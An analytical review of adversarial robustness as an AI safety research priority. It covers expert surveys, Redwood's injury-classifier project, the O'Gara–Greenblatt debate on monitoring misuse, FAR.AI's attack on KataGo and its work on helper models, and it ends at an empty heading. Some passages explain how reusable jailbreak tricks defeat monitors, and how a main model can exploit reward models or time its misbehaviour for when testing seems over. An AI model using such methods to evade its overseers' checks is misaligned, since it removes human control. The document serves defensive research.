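| Area | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending against poisoned training data and hidden backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 | 14.06 | 36 |
| Adversarial training for more robust alignment | 3.80 | 3.60 | 5 | 13.68 | 42 |
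| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 | 12.19 | 51 |
| Robustness to small adversarial changes | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 | 9.75 | 65 |
| Stopping attackers from copying or degrading a model through its inputs and outputs | 3.00 | 2.67 | 4 and 3 | 8.00 | 73 |

None of these areas averaged 4 ("agree") on either question. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.70 from nine raters, and the top area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, scored 21.25 from three or four raters. Most of the academic literature is about the robustness of vision systems, which received too few ratings to rank.

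With so few raters, the exact ranks mean very little. If one of the four people who rated jailbreaks and prompt injection had scored the area one point higher on both questions, it would have come joint 37th, and one point lower on both would have put it 61st. Different people also rated different groups of areas, so generous raters could lift a whole subject above another. O'Brien and colleagues asked readers to treat the results as one piece of evidence among many.

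Comparisons within a group are safer. The survey's robustness category had five areas with four raters each, probably the same four people. They gave their highest score, 17.00, to methods for controlling models that developers don't trust, and their lowest to robustness against small changes. Jailbreaks and prompt injection came fourth. These respondents had chosen robustness as a subject they knew, so one might expect them to favour it. Their lukewarm ratings for most of it are therefore more informative than the rank of 51st, but there were only four raters, and specialists may be unusually aware of how little progress their own field is making.

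O'Brien and colleagues identified several areas that respondents considered very important but too hard to make much progress on with $10 million. One was controlling access to a model's weights, which averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. The five areas in the table scored too low on importance to make that list, so robustness's ratings may not be fully explained by $10 million being too little for such a hard problem.

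Research areas within the same field can also rank far apart. In interpretability, testing and applying methods came 13th, while tracing the features and circuits inside a model came 60th. Whether robustness ranks above interpretability therefore depends on which projects a funder is comparing.

### The Singapore Consensus

Governments may pay more attention to documents that many experts have signed than to a survey of 53. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference in April 2025, divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Robustness against attack falls mainly under development. The document doesn't rank research directions, as O'Brien and colleagues noted when explaining why a survey was needed.

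*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* revises the original consensus, following a second conference in May 2026. Its lead writers include Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including Hendrycks. It keeps the three original areas and adds a fourth, on making society more resilient when prevention fails. Adversarial robustness is one of seven topics in the part on designing and building systems. Red-teaming is listed separately, under checking that a system works as intended.

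In their short section on robustness, Casper and Mindermann describe adversarial training as a standard but flawed defence and call better training methods a key challenge. As evidence, they cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial systems. That number depends on how many people took part and for how long, so it shows that the safeguards can be broken but not whether they are improving. Casper and Mindermann also report that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs, and suggest that further progress may take both more computing power and new algorithms.

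The 2026 edition doesn't rank its topics either, but its executive summary calls some priorities critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models (which anyone can download) safer, and evaluating and controlling AI systems that might resist oversight. Robustness isn't named in that list, but it is part of the misuse priority, since Casper and Mindermann warn that people can consistently get around the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. Elsewhere they include persistent jailbreaks among four recent developments that call for more research on building safe systems, and they list defences against prompt injection among the priorities for AI agents.

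The priority placed on open-weight models points to a limit on how much robustness can reduce misuse. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it or switch off its filters, so a closed model that resists every jailbreak may only delay a determined attacker until an open model catches up. That delay can still be valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare. The limit doesn't apply to reward models and monitors, which developers run themselves.

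The Singapore documents are good evidence that robustness belongs in a national research programme. They don't help a funder choose between robustness and something else, because more than 100 contributors can agree that a topic matters without agreeing on what to give up for it.

### High importance and the next dollar

The 2022 marks show how a field can get top marks for importance and still be a poor use of additional funding. Hendrycks and his co-author didn't define how much a mark for neglectedness was worth, but two of their comparisons allow a rough estimate. They thought that perhaps about three times as many people worked on how models express uncertainty, which has one mark, as on anomaly detection, which has two. They also noted that the most-cited paper on anomaly detection had a little over 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness, which has one mark, had more than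 10,000. If one mark represents a three- to tenfold difference, the two-mark gap between adversarial robustness and honest AI represents a ten- to hundredfold difference.

If returns are logarithmic, an extra researcher would then have achieved ten to a hundred times as much in honest AI as in robustness, although the two areas had the same marks for importance and tractability. This estimate is crude because citations are a poor measure of headcount. It also applies to robustness as a whole, and most of the difference could disappear for the parts they considered neglected, such as unforeseen attacks on large models. FAR.AI also rates the field as crowded, but works on parts of it.

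Those parts may not be a good use of funding, even though they are neglected. The experts in the 2025 survey rated work on jailbreaks and prompt injection separately from the older work on small changes, and on average they were only slightly more positive than neutral about what $10 million would achieve for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Casper and Mindermann believe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, additional money might do more good by getting companies to use those methods than by funding more research.

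All the scores are also old. Hendrycks and his co-author gave theirs before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and before jailbreaks were a commercial problem. The survey closed in March 2025, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that by the time they published, models trained to reason at length had already raised new problems. The 2026 Singapore document, which has no scores, is the only one that takes account of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models.

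Preventing misuse has probably become more important since the survey. Several developers now say they can't rule out a high risk of their models helping with biological weapons, and companies have given AI agents access to email accounts and private files, where prompt injection can do serious damage. Neglectedness has probably fallen, because the same companies have more reason to pay for defences. Tractability is harder to judge. Attacks now take more effort, which suggests that spending on defences can provide some protection, but the survey's raters were estimating what $10 million from outside would add, and much of the recent improvement came from the developers themselves.

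## Redwood Research: an adversarial training project and the argument that misuse can be managed without robust models

Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked on adversarial robustness in 2021 and 2022. It studied attacks that can take any form, which Hendrycks and his co-author considered a neglected part of the field, but made much less progress than it had hoped. In January 2024, one of its researchers argued that AI companies could prevent catastrophic misuse without making their models much more robust.

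### The injury classifier

Redwood had about ten people when Buck Shlegeris, its chief technology officer, introduced it in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021). Its board included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who proposed the adversarial training project, and Karnofsky, who had developed the framework of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

The project was about misalignment more than misuse. A capable AI system might behave well throughout training and then do something irreversible once people relied on it. Good average performance is little reassurance when a single failure could do permanent damage. Redwood wanted to know whether adversarial training could nearly eliminate one particular kind of bad behaviour, whatever the input.

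*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries to fictional characters as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury. If the estimate was too high, the system discarded the sentence and generated new ones until one passed. An injury that the classifier let through counted as a catastrophic failure.

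People can recognise an injury in a story fairly easily, but no simple program can. This made the task realistic, but it also slowed the research. After an automated attack has altered a passage until the classifier approves it, somebody still has to check that the passage describes an injury. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, pointed out that if the team had had a model that could check this reliably, it should have used that model as the classifier.

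The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 passages labelled by contractors, and then attacked it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the versions that the classifier accepted. This produced 12,514 examples, though only 21% of them turned out to contain an injury.
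- Contractors rewrote violent passages using software that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This produced 4,904 examples.

After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data it had collected. It removed an ordinary passage for every adversarial one it added, so any improvement came from the type of examples, not the number.

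### What the training changed

| | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| How often raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones | 49.3% | 49.4% |

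Adversarial training roughly doubled the attackers' work and did no measurable harm to ordinary performance. In image classification, by contrast, robust networks make several times as many mistakes on ordinary inputs as standard ones. The failures also became milder. In the worst of ten sampled failures of the first classifier, one character tells another that the injured hand is their only one. In the worst of ten sampled from the final classifier, a character meets her father in the afterlife, which implies only that he has died at some point. But a single researcher graded these samples, so they are weak evidence.

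Doubling the work isn't much protection when attacks took so little work to begin with. Thirteen minutes of a contractor's time cost Redwood about $8. If each further programme of attacks and retraining multiplied the time needed by 2.2, as this one did for attackers without the software, it would take about five more to raise 44 minutes to a working week. This is only an illustration, since later rounds could be harder or easier.

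Most of the reliability on ordinary text came from a strict threshold. The final system rejected any sentence the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to involve injury, and so discarded a quarter of harmless sentences. The stories were no worse, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways and the generator could try again. Ziegler expected such a strict threshold to hurt performance more in tasks with few good answers. A company that blocked a quarter of its customers' harmless requests would quickly lose customers.

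The team couldn't tell whether adversarial training had made ordinary failures rarer. There were only two misses in 2,447 injuries, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340. One reason to search deliberately for very rare failures is that ordinary sampling doesn't scale to the reliability Redwood wanted. To be 95% confident that fewer than one completion in a million is harmful, a tester would need about three million completions with no failures, and Redwood had paid for two labels on each of about 100,000.

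Even those 100,000 test passages covered a narrow range. The team had accidentally sorted its stories alphabetically before choosing which to use, so the generator learned mostly from fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan (2022) suggested that injuries in *Alice in Wonderland* stories might look rather different.

### The team's own verdict

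Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". A month later, posting as dmz (2022), he wrote more bluntly in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had wanted a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. He also regretted that Redwood's first blog post about the results had been too positive.

After the paper came out, a researcher spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting software to build a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier estimated a 0.10% chance of injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. The team also found that the classifier had hardly learned from the adversarial examples. At a 50% threshold, it labeled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although most contained injuries.

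In the retrospective, Redwood blames several choices. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, small for a language model, and may not have been able to learn much from the examples. The contractors had an incentive to write borderline cases, because Redwood asked them to push the score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the passage. The contractors also reused a handful of tricks, and the team updated its model only once while they were using the software. More frequent updates would have stopped those tricks from working and forced the contractors to find new ones.

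The 2.2-fold increase in attack time may also overstate how much harder the classifier became to fool for attackers whose style differed from the contractors'. Ziegler suspected that it had learned to flag text in the contractors' style more readily, without getting better at spotting injuries in other text. Redwood's own researchers, who used other tactics, found more blatant failures than the contractors did.

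The task was partly to blame, because a classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, without "trying" to let an injury through. Ziegler would have preferred a task in which only a competent model could cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking the computers it runs on and showing its operators false readings. That kind of catastrophe should be easier to avoid in one respect, since the model only has to refrain from a complicated plan.

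A commenter on the retrospective gave the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, which recognised the injury when asked to go through the text step by step. This is limited evidence that a better model would have solved the problem. Redwood's side replied that GPT-3's success was unsurprising, because the passage came from an attack on a different model, and that the important question was how long it would take to find a passage that fooled GPT-3.

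### What the project says about tractability

Ziegler concluded only that researchers shouldn't expect to achieve robustness in hard settings easily, "while making lots of mistakes", and that the project gave little evidence about what better execution on a more manageable task could achieve. That seems right, because one attempt by a small team with a small model can't show that the problem is intractable, and the team could name several improvements it hadn't tried.

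But the main changes to the task and the model would have meant starting again almost from scratch, and Redwood decided that it could learn faster from simple tasks that a program can check. It's hard to say what the classifier cost. When a critic put Redwood's funding at $20 million, Thomas, its chief executive, replied that about a third of that was for running Constellation, a shared workspace. That leaves at most about $13 million for all of Redwood's research, of which the classifier was one part. O'Brien and colleagues asked their experts to consider spending on roughly this scale, and the experts' doubts about what $10 million would achieve look reasonable given Redwood's result.

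Thomas agreed that Redwood's project most closely resembled academic efforts to collect text examples designed to fool a model, such as Meta's Dynabench. He had fooled a Dynabench model by hand in about ten minutes, but needed Redwood's software to fool Redwood's classifier. So the project may have improved on earlier work while still falling far short of its goal.

The adversarial training team moved to the simpler tasks. Shlegeris was leading Redwood's interpretability research when he appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The organisation later focused on keeping possibly misaligned models under control.

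### O'Gara's case for more research

In *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (December 2023), Aidan O'Gara cited Redwood's disappointing results as evidence that more people should work on robustness. Earlier discussions of robustness in AI safety had mostly concerned helper models. O'Gara based the argument on misuse, particularly the danger that a future model would help someone build a biological weapon.

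He argued that future models may contain enough knowledge to cause a catastrophe, so developers will want them to refuse dangerous requests. He added that users can already get around refusals, and that a decade of research on other kinds of model suggests that scaling up the usual methods won't soon prevent this. He concluded that researchers, companies and donors should all do more about the problem, because it matters and isn't about to be solved.

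The numbers he collected also show that testing a model with only one attack can make it look much safer than it is. An automated search for strings of text got GPT-4 to misbehave in 46.9% of attempts and Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, in only 2.1%. Another method, which persuaded models to adopt a different persona, succeeded 42.5% of the time with GPT-4 and 61.0% with Claude 2.

O'Gara didn't think a defence had to be perfect. Few people can invent a new attack, and many can only type a cleverly worded request, so a defence that stops ordinary users still prevents some harm. A company selling access to a model can also see what users type and close their accounts, an advantage that the image-classifier literature had mostly ignored. He wanted more research that gave defenders such advantages.

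His argument therefore depends less on a breakthrough than the argument from proxies, which is strongest when a proxy has almost no errors. Doubling the time a would-be terrorist needs may be enough to make them give up or get them caught.

### Greenblatt's plan

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with almost all of this but thought O'Gara had underestimated the alternatives. He first answered in a comment, then expanded it into a post, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. His plan is a fault-tolerant design meant to catch clever users even though they will be able to fool any one model.

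The argument rests on a guess about how a chatbot would help a bioterrorist. Greenblatt imagined a small group that lacks top experts, gets stuck repeatedly, and needs the equivalent of many hours of advice. That would take at least hundreds of queries, perhaps thousands, so the company running the chatbot would have many chances to notice.

The company would first remove dangerous biology from its main model's training data. Scientists who needed that knowledge would use a separate service that required a passport and cost perhaps five times as much. The identity check would make it hard for banned users to open new accounts and would let the police identify users.

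Several monitoring models, deliberately made different from each other, would then read the traffic on this service. One might see only the questions, another only the answers, and others a paraphrase or a version with random parts missing. An attack that depends on exact wording might fool the main model but fail against a monitor that never sees that wording. However, hiding information also makes a monitor worse at its ordinary job.

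Human experts would read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1% of the total. If they found an attempt at bioterrorism, the company would ban the user permanently and report them to the FBI. An attempted jailbreak alone would be enough for a ban. Attackers usually improve by trial and error, and this plan is meant to remove them after one failure.

Greenblatt also proposed a test of the plan. Several teams of biologists and language-model experts, who knew the general design, would try to get answers to about 50 varied bioterrorism questions. If any team could do so without a very high chance of being caught, the plan would have failed. The teams could practise first on a copy built from open models, as a real attacker might.

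Thousands of people already commit cybercrime for a living, so he expected a model to do harm mainly by making their work cheaper. He guessed that keeping damage below $100 million might require limiting a company's users to 100,000 criminal queries, which works out to about $1,000 of damage per query. The company could therefore miss many more queries than in the biological case. But it would have to apply the monitoring to its main product, where customers might not accept passport checks or strangers reading their conversations.

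*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, divides misuse into three stages, which it calls the "Misuse Chain." Technical safeguards of this kind cover only the first stage, in which someone gains the ability to do harm, but other measures can act later.

### How often the monitor must be right

Greenblatt supposed that the company could afford to check 0.1% of queries by hand, which means a false positive rate of about 0.1% if nearly all users are harmless. He supposed also that the monitors, at that setting, caught only 5% of a skilled attacker's dangerous queries. If an attacker needs n queries and the monitors catch each with probability p, then

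chance of catching the attacker = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 100, the probability of at least one detection is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A monitor that misses 19 of every 20 dangerous queries would still catch almost everyone who needed to make 100 of them. O'Gara thought that Claude 2 could probably already meet this standard.

The result depends heavily on the number of queries. Greenblatt acknowledged that a model might be dangerous after only 1 to 30 queries, for example by supplying a few very good ideas, though he thought this less likely. The table shows how the result changes with fewer queries, and how good the monitors would have to be to restore the 99.4%.

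| Queries the attacker needs | Chance of being caught at 5% per query | Expected successes among 200 attackers | Detection per query needed for 99.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 1.2 | 5% |
| 30 | 78.5% | 43 | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 120 | 40% |
| 1 | 5% | 190 | 99.4% |

The plan makes robustness unnecessary only for slow attacks. If an attacker needs only one answer, the monitor has to be almost perfect, and the company still has the problem the plan was meant to avoid.

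A large number of attackers is also a problem. If 200 independent attackers make 100 queries each, about one will get through on average, with a 70% chance that at least one does. Greenblatt anticipated this and proposed that if the FBI had more than three open investigations into bioweapons attempts using the company's models, the company should shut the service or pay for much better monitoring. This would help if attackers arrived gradually, but not much if the first successful one arrived before that many investigations had opened.

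Small improvements in the monitor would make this plan much safer. Raising detection from 5% to 9.4% per query would cut the expected number of successes among 200 attackers from 1.2 to 0.01, a reduction of more than a hundredfold. Redwood's classifier project was disappointing because it only doubled the difficulty of an attack. Doubling that difficulty isn't the same as nearly doubling a monitor's detection rate, but the comparison shows why modest progress on robustness could still be worth funding.

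### When one trick works every time

The calculation assumes that the monitor's chance of catching each query is independent of whether it caught earlier ones. But jailbreaks can often be reused. Someone who finds a code or writing style that the monitor can't interpret may be able to use it for every question.

Suppose one attacker in five knows such a trick and the other four face the usual 5% risk on each query. Over a hundred queries, the chance of catching an attacker is then 0.8 × 99.4%, or 79.5%, and more queries can never raise it above 80%. In the extreme case, a monitor could average 5% by catching one attacker in twenty on every query and never catching the other nineteen. A hundred queries would then give the company no better chance of catching an attacker than a single query would.

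Greenblatt aims to prevent this with varied monitors, random paraphrasing and a rule that rejects anything the monitors can't recognise as biology. These measures may work, but O'Gara cited research from 2017 that gives reason for caution. Researchers combined several weak defences against image attacks, and an attacker who knew about the combination still beat it.

Greenblatt replied that such attackers could keep trying, while a real one would risk a ban with each attempt. O'Gara said that people had achieved similar success rates against Claude models protected by several defences. But he accepted that, as far as he knew, Anthropic didn't ban those who tried, so banning, the most important part of the plan, hadn't been tested. Attackers can try to get around bans by developing a trick on an open model and hoping that it carries over, as attacks on image classifiers sometimes did.

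The calculation also assumes that human reviewers recognise a dangerous query when they see it. Suppose a service handles ten million queries, 100 of them from an attacker. The monitors flag about 10,000 harmless queries and five dangerous ones, which the attacker has written to look harmless. If reviewers recognise only half of the dangerous queries flagged, the detection rate per query falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of catching the attacker falls from 99.4% to 92%.

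O'Gara proposed a research project to test such a system in a simulated company with a fixed budget for human review and a vast set of queries, each linked to an identity. He suggested a trillion queries, 100 of them malicious. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a billion harmless queries would go to reviewers, so even a monitor good enough for Greenblatt's example would flag far too many queries in this one. Greenblatt said his belief in the plan could be proved wrong if realistic red teams kept beating it, so both of them should want this experiment.

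### What human review would cost

O'Gara pointed out that the plan still relies on automated monitors, and that the easier they are to fool, the more people the company has to employ. A company could do without the monitors only by having people read everything, so he estimated what that would cost.

ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's subscription service, cost $20 a month. He assumed that a subscriber makes 10 queries a day and that a reviewer needs 15 seconds for each, which comes to 1.25 hours of reading per subscriber per month. That would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour, $12.50 at $10 an hour and $18.75, almost the whole subscription, at $15 an hour. For a service as large as Google Search, with about three trillion searches a year, he estimated a cost of $30 billion a year at one cent per search, or about two-thirds of the search business's profit.

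If a monitor could safely discard 99% of queries, these costs would fall by 99%. O'Gara argued that a monitor has to be robust before anyone can trust it to do this. Greenblatt thought this was the wrong test, since his plan needs the monitor to find only one dangerous query from each attacker. His argument is stronger than O'Gara's for slow attacks on a service with identity checks. The cost remains uncertain for a mass-market product, where the company may not know who its users are and each flagged query takes more than 15 seconds to review.

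The plan also places some burden on honest users. A biology student who makes 1,000 queries can expect a reviewer to read roughly one of them. Although a review is not a ban, a commenter on Greenblatt's post worried that students would move to a competitor with fewer checks, and that companies would relax their own checks to keep these users. Greenblatt was unsure that companies would adopt the plan by default, but they have since deployed several parts of it.

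### Where the plan stops working

As Greenblatt and O'Gara both said, neither robustness nor monitoring protects a model that anyone can download. Greenblatt argued that developers shouldn't release the weights of models that make bioweapons much easier to build, at least until there are strong defences against such weapons. O'Gara assumed that closed models would remain more dangerous than open ones. A commenter who tested models for biological risks told Greenblatt that open models were the hard part of the problem, and that existing ones might already be dangerous after retraining. Greenblatt doubted that they made a bioweapon even four times easier to build.

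One commenter agreed with the plan for the near term but expected some future systems to be better than human experts at designing dangerous substances, so that a single good answer might be enough to cause harm. The commenter argued that states would have a reason to attack such a model, whereas they could hire experts instead of attacking an expert-level one. Greenblatt replied that by then AI might have transformed the world so much that humans no longer had to deal with the problem. He made an exception for specialised tools that design drugs or viruses. For these he suggested having a person screen every request, though he admitted that the prospect was still frightening.

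He conceded from the beginning that more robust models would make misuse notably easier to prevent, and wrote that improvements in individual models would still "help considerably". He also thought it plausible that the first dangerous models would be much more robust by default because of their size or design, though he was very uncertain. So he and O'Gara disagree mostly about whether better robustness is necessary and how much effort it deserves compared with other work.

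### Misuse against misalignment

Greenblatt doubted that misuse through a company's service was the best problem for most people to work on, even if his safeguards failed. Large-scale hacking and propaganda would need so many queries that society would probably notice before the harm became extreme, and governments could then restrict access. He thought a bioterrorist with an AI adviser would still face practical obstacles in the laboratory, though he acknowledged that people who knew more than he did were more worried. AI companies also have a commercial incentive to pay for prevention, because they could lose a great deal if their products helped cause a disaster.

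He therefore considered work on misalignment more valuable for most researchers. O'Gara answered that if catastrophes are hard to cause, people should also worry less that an AI system acting on its own will suddenly cause one. Greenblatt agreed, but not to the extent O'Gara might think.

If robustness is mainly about misuse, Greenblatt's argument is a strong reason not to give it priority. A donor would be paying for something that companies want anyway and that other safeguards can partly replace. But Greenblatt's post deliberately leaves misalignment aside, so it weakens only the misuse case. Redwood's classifier project began with the fear of a misaligned model, and its two measures correspond roughly to two ways such a model might escape detection. It could fail at random so rarely that testers never see a failure, or it could wait for some sign that testing is over. An AI system can't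 be banned after its first offence the way a customer can, and helper models need robustness too.

O'Gara wanted robustness to count as useful safety research, with a place in courses and research agendas, but thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of what safety-focused researchers produced. He didn't say it was the best choice for any particular person, so someone could agree with him and still follow Greenblatt's advice when choosing a job.

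### Room for newcomers

O'Gara's remaining argument was about the field's growth. He expected 10,000 people to be working on AI safety later in the decade, and worried that the field was concentrating on a few subjects that couldn't absorb so many, mainly interpretability and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily judge themselves). If returns diminish within each subject, a larger field should cover more subjects, and one that isn't promising enough for an organisation with a dozen researchers might be a sensible choice for the thousandth researcher to enter the field.

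The field hasn't grown that fast. If it kept growing at its recent rate of 21% a year, it would have about 1,600 technical researchers by 2030 and reach 10,000 only around 2040. Under O'Gara's ceiling, between 80 and 160 of the researchers in 2030 could work on robustness, compared with 500 to 1,000 in the field he imagined.

Robustness may already be near that ceiling, since it accounts for 13% of safety papers at the main conferences. Many people who write those papers are academics who wouldn't call themselves safety researchers, so the share among the people O'Gara had in mind could be lower. But a funder can't use his argument to justify a large expansion without first checking how many of those people already work on robustness.

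A research area can also absorb many people without using them well. Robustness has public models and standard attacks, so newcomers can start quickly, but the same conditions helped produce thousands of papers on image defences that taught the field very little. Redwood's experience suggests that useful work needs more than willing newcomers. Its contractors, who were told only to lower a score, kept finding the same borderline failures, while the researchers who understood the system found the serious ones.

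## FAR.AI: rating robustness crowded and working on it anyway

In 2023, the research group FAR.AI judged that plenty of people already worked on adversarial robustness and that progress was slow, much as Hendrycks and his co-author had the year before. FAR.AI has nevertheless worked on it ever since, largely because of what its researchers found when they attacked a Go program.

### The attack on KataGo

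KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo was searching 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players.

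Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights. The team first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

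An earlier adversary took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo when KataGo played without searching ahead. The team blocked that attack with a simple rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the protected version, and the new adversary found the deeper weakness that led to the 97.3% win rate.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game into a type of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before a decisive loss.

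Wang and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to attack. KataGo outperforms people by a wide margin, whereas the language models of the time were worse than people at many tasks. Go is also a contest, so a program trained to win should learn to resist opponents, and KataGo checks its initial evaluations by searching ahead. More searching helped, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

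The result disproves the claim that superhuman average-case performance is enough to make a system robust. It doesn't show that every capable system has a similar weakness, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and beat a KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. Other players have since used it against several more programs. But the programs have similar designs and training, so they are closer to one example than to several independent ones.

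How worrying the required computing power is depends on the threat model. Few criminals could afford 14% of the computing power used to train a leading language model, and a company wouldn't let them run its model that freely. But when a training process searches for mistakes in a reward model, the developer pays for the search and gives it unlimited access.

### Why FAR.AI worries about helper models

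FAR.AI built its research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), around this second kind of attacker. Most plans for aligning an advanced AI system rely on helper models. If the main model learns to exploit a helper, it can become misaligned while the helper's output shows no problem. FAR.AI considered this more serious than weaknesses in the main model itself, since an aligned main model might be able to fix its own weaknesses.

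The risk depends on how well the main model can fool the helper and on whether anything pushes it to do so. FAR.AI gave subjective ratings for five methods.

| Method | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
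| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Reward models and scalable oversight are the riskiest cases because developers train the main model to raise a helper model's score, so the main model can learn to exploit the helper without planning to deceive anyone. Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, and developers penalize the main model for drifting too far from its original version partly to prevent this.

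Imitation learning trains a model to copy human demonstrations, which gives it little incentive to fool anyone but limits its abilities to about the human level. Iterated distillation and amplification tries to exceed that limit by letting an imitating model consult copies of itself, then training a new model to match the result. The copies have an incentive to avoid questions that would confuse them, but they share the same weaknesses, and one bad answer could cause errors in the others.

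Auditing tools only inspect the main model, so it gets no direct reward for fooling them. That protection weakens if developers adjust the training and try again after a failed inspection. FAR.AI doubted that a company would abandon a very expensive model over one failed check, and each retry is another chance for training to produce a model that passes without being safe.

### The odds of a solution in time

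FAR.AI's researchers also estimated when adversarial robustness would be solved relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society.

| Adversarial robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

They consider robustness solved if nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since an AI system that attackers could always trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still pass.

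The 20% covers both a sudden breakthrough and gradual progress as AI's general abilities improve. It also covers the possibility that today's systems are easy to fool because they don't really understand much, in which case transformative AI may be decades away and much of the problem may disappear before it arrives. FAR.AI thought a solution was more likely after transformative AI arrived, when large parts of the economy would depend on vulnerable systems and AI could do much of the research. It compared this with cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades until modern ciphers gave codemakers the advantage. The 35% reflects the possibility that attacks will always improve as fast as defences, since even intelligent beings can be manipulated, as cults do with some people.

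For funders, the timing in these 2023 guesses matters more than the 35% chance of "never", which reduces the value of research by only about a third in Cotton-Barratt's formula. A method for building robust reward models can't help align the first transformative AI systems if it arrives after them, and FAR.AI gave only a 20% chance that one would arrive before. In the 45% case where it arrives later, somebody will eventually pay for the work anyway, so funding it now is useful mainly if that makes the method arrive before transformative AI.

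### Fault-tolerant design as a rival

FAR.AI rated adversarial robustness low on neglectedness and low to medium on tractability. It preferred fault-tolerant design, which it called "highly neglected and plausibly tractable". Fault-tolerant design limits the damage a failure can cause, much as a computer-security team might restrict what a program is allowed to do instead of fixing its bugs. Greenblatt's plan for misuse takes the same approach, but in fault-tolerant design the possible attacker is the main model.

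The agenda contains several ideas for doing this:

- Keep the main model away from helpers it doesn't need, and don't train on the results of their inspections.
- Use several helpers that work in different ways, so that fooling one still leaves others to raise the alarm.
- Search less hard for high scores, for example by having an imitation-trained model write several answers and keeping the one the helper likes best.
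- Return the main model to an earlier saved version from time to time and retrain it with the current, better-informed helper. The helper then only has to avoid falling for the same trick twice, and a large difference between the old and new results may reveal an exploit.

On FAR.AI's own figures, the case for funding fault-tolerant design first is fairly strong. The field is less crowded than robustness research, and the work is also useful if robustness comes too late for the first transformative systems, which FAR.AI puts at 45%, and perhaps in some of the cases where it never comes, which it puts at 35%. Robustness research won't be of much use for helper models unless it changes those odds.

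But nobody had shown that fault-tolerant design would work, and FAR.AI said it needed more development. An attack on one model often works on others, so several helpers may fail together. The design also needs some component that developers can trust, although securing one small component should be easier than securing a whole system. Making each helper harder to fool would make the design cheaper, since developers would need fewer of them.

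Fault-tolerant design is probably less neglected now than in 2023, so FAR.AI's rating from that year is probably out of date. AI control, a still-small field that develops ways to use models safely even if they are misaligned, addresses many of the same problems. FAR.AI and Redwood held the second annual conference on AI control in April 2026, with 200 participants, and FAR.AI reports on its *News* page that leading AI companies have begun to use control methods.

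### Why FAR.AI kept working on robustness

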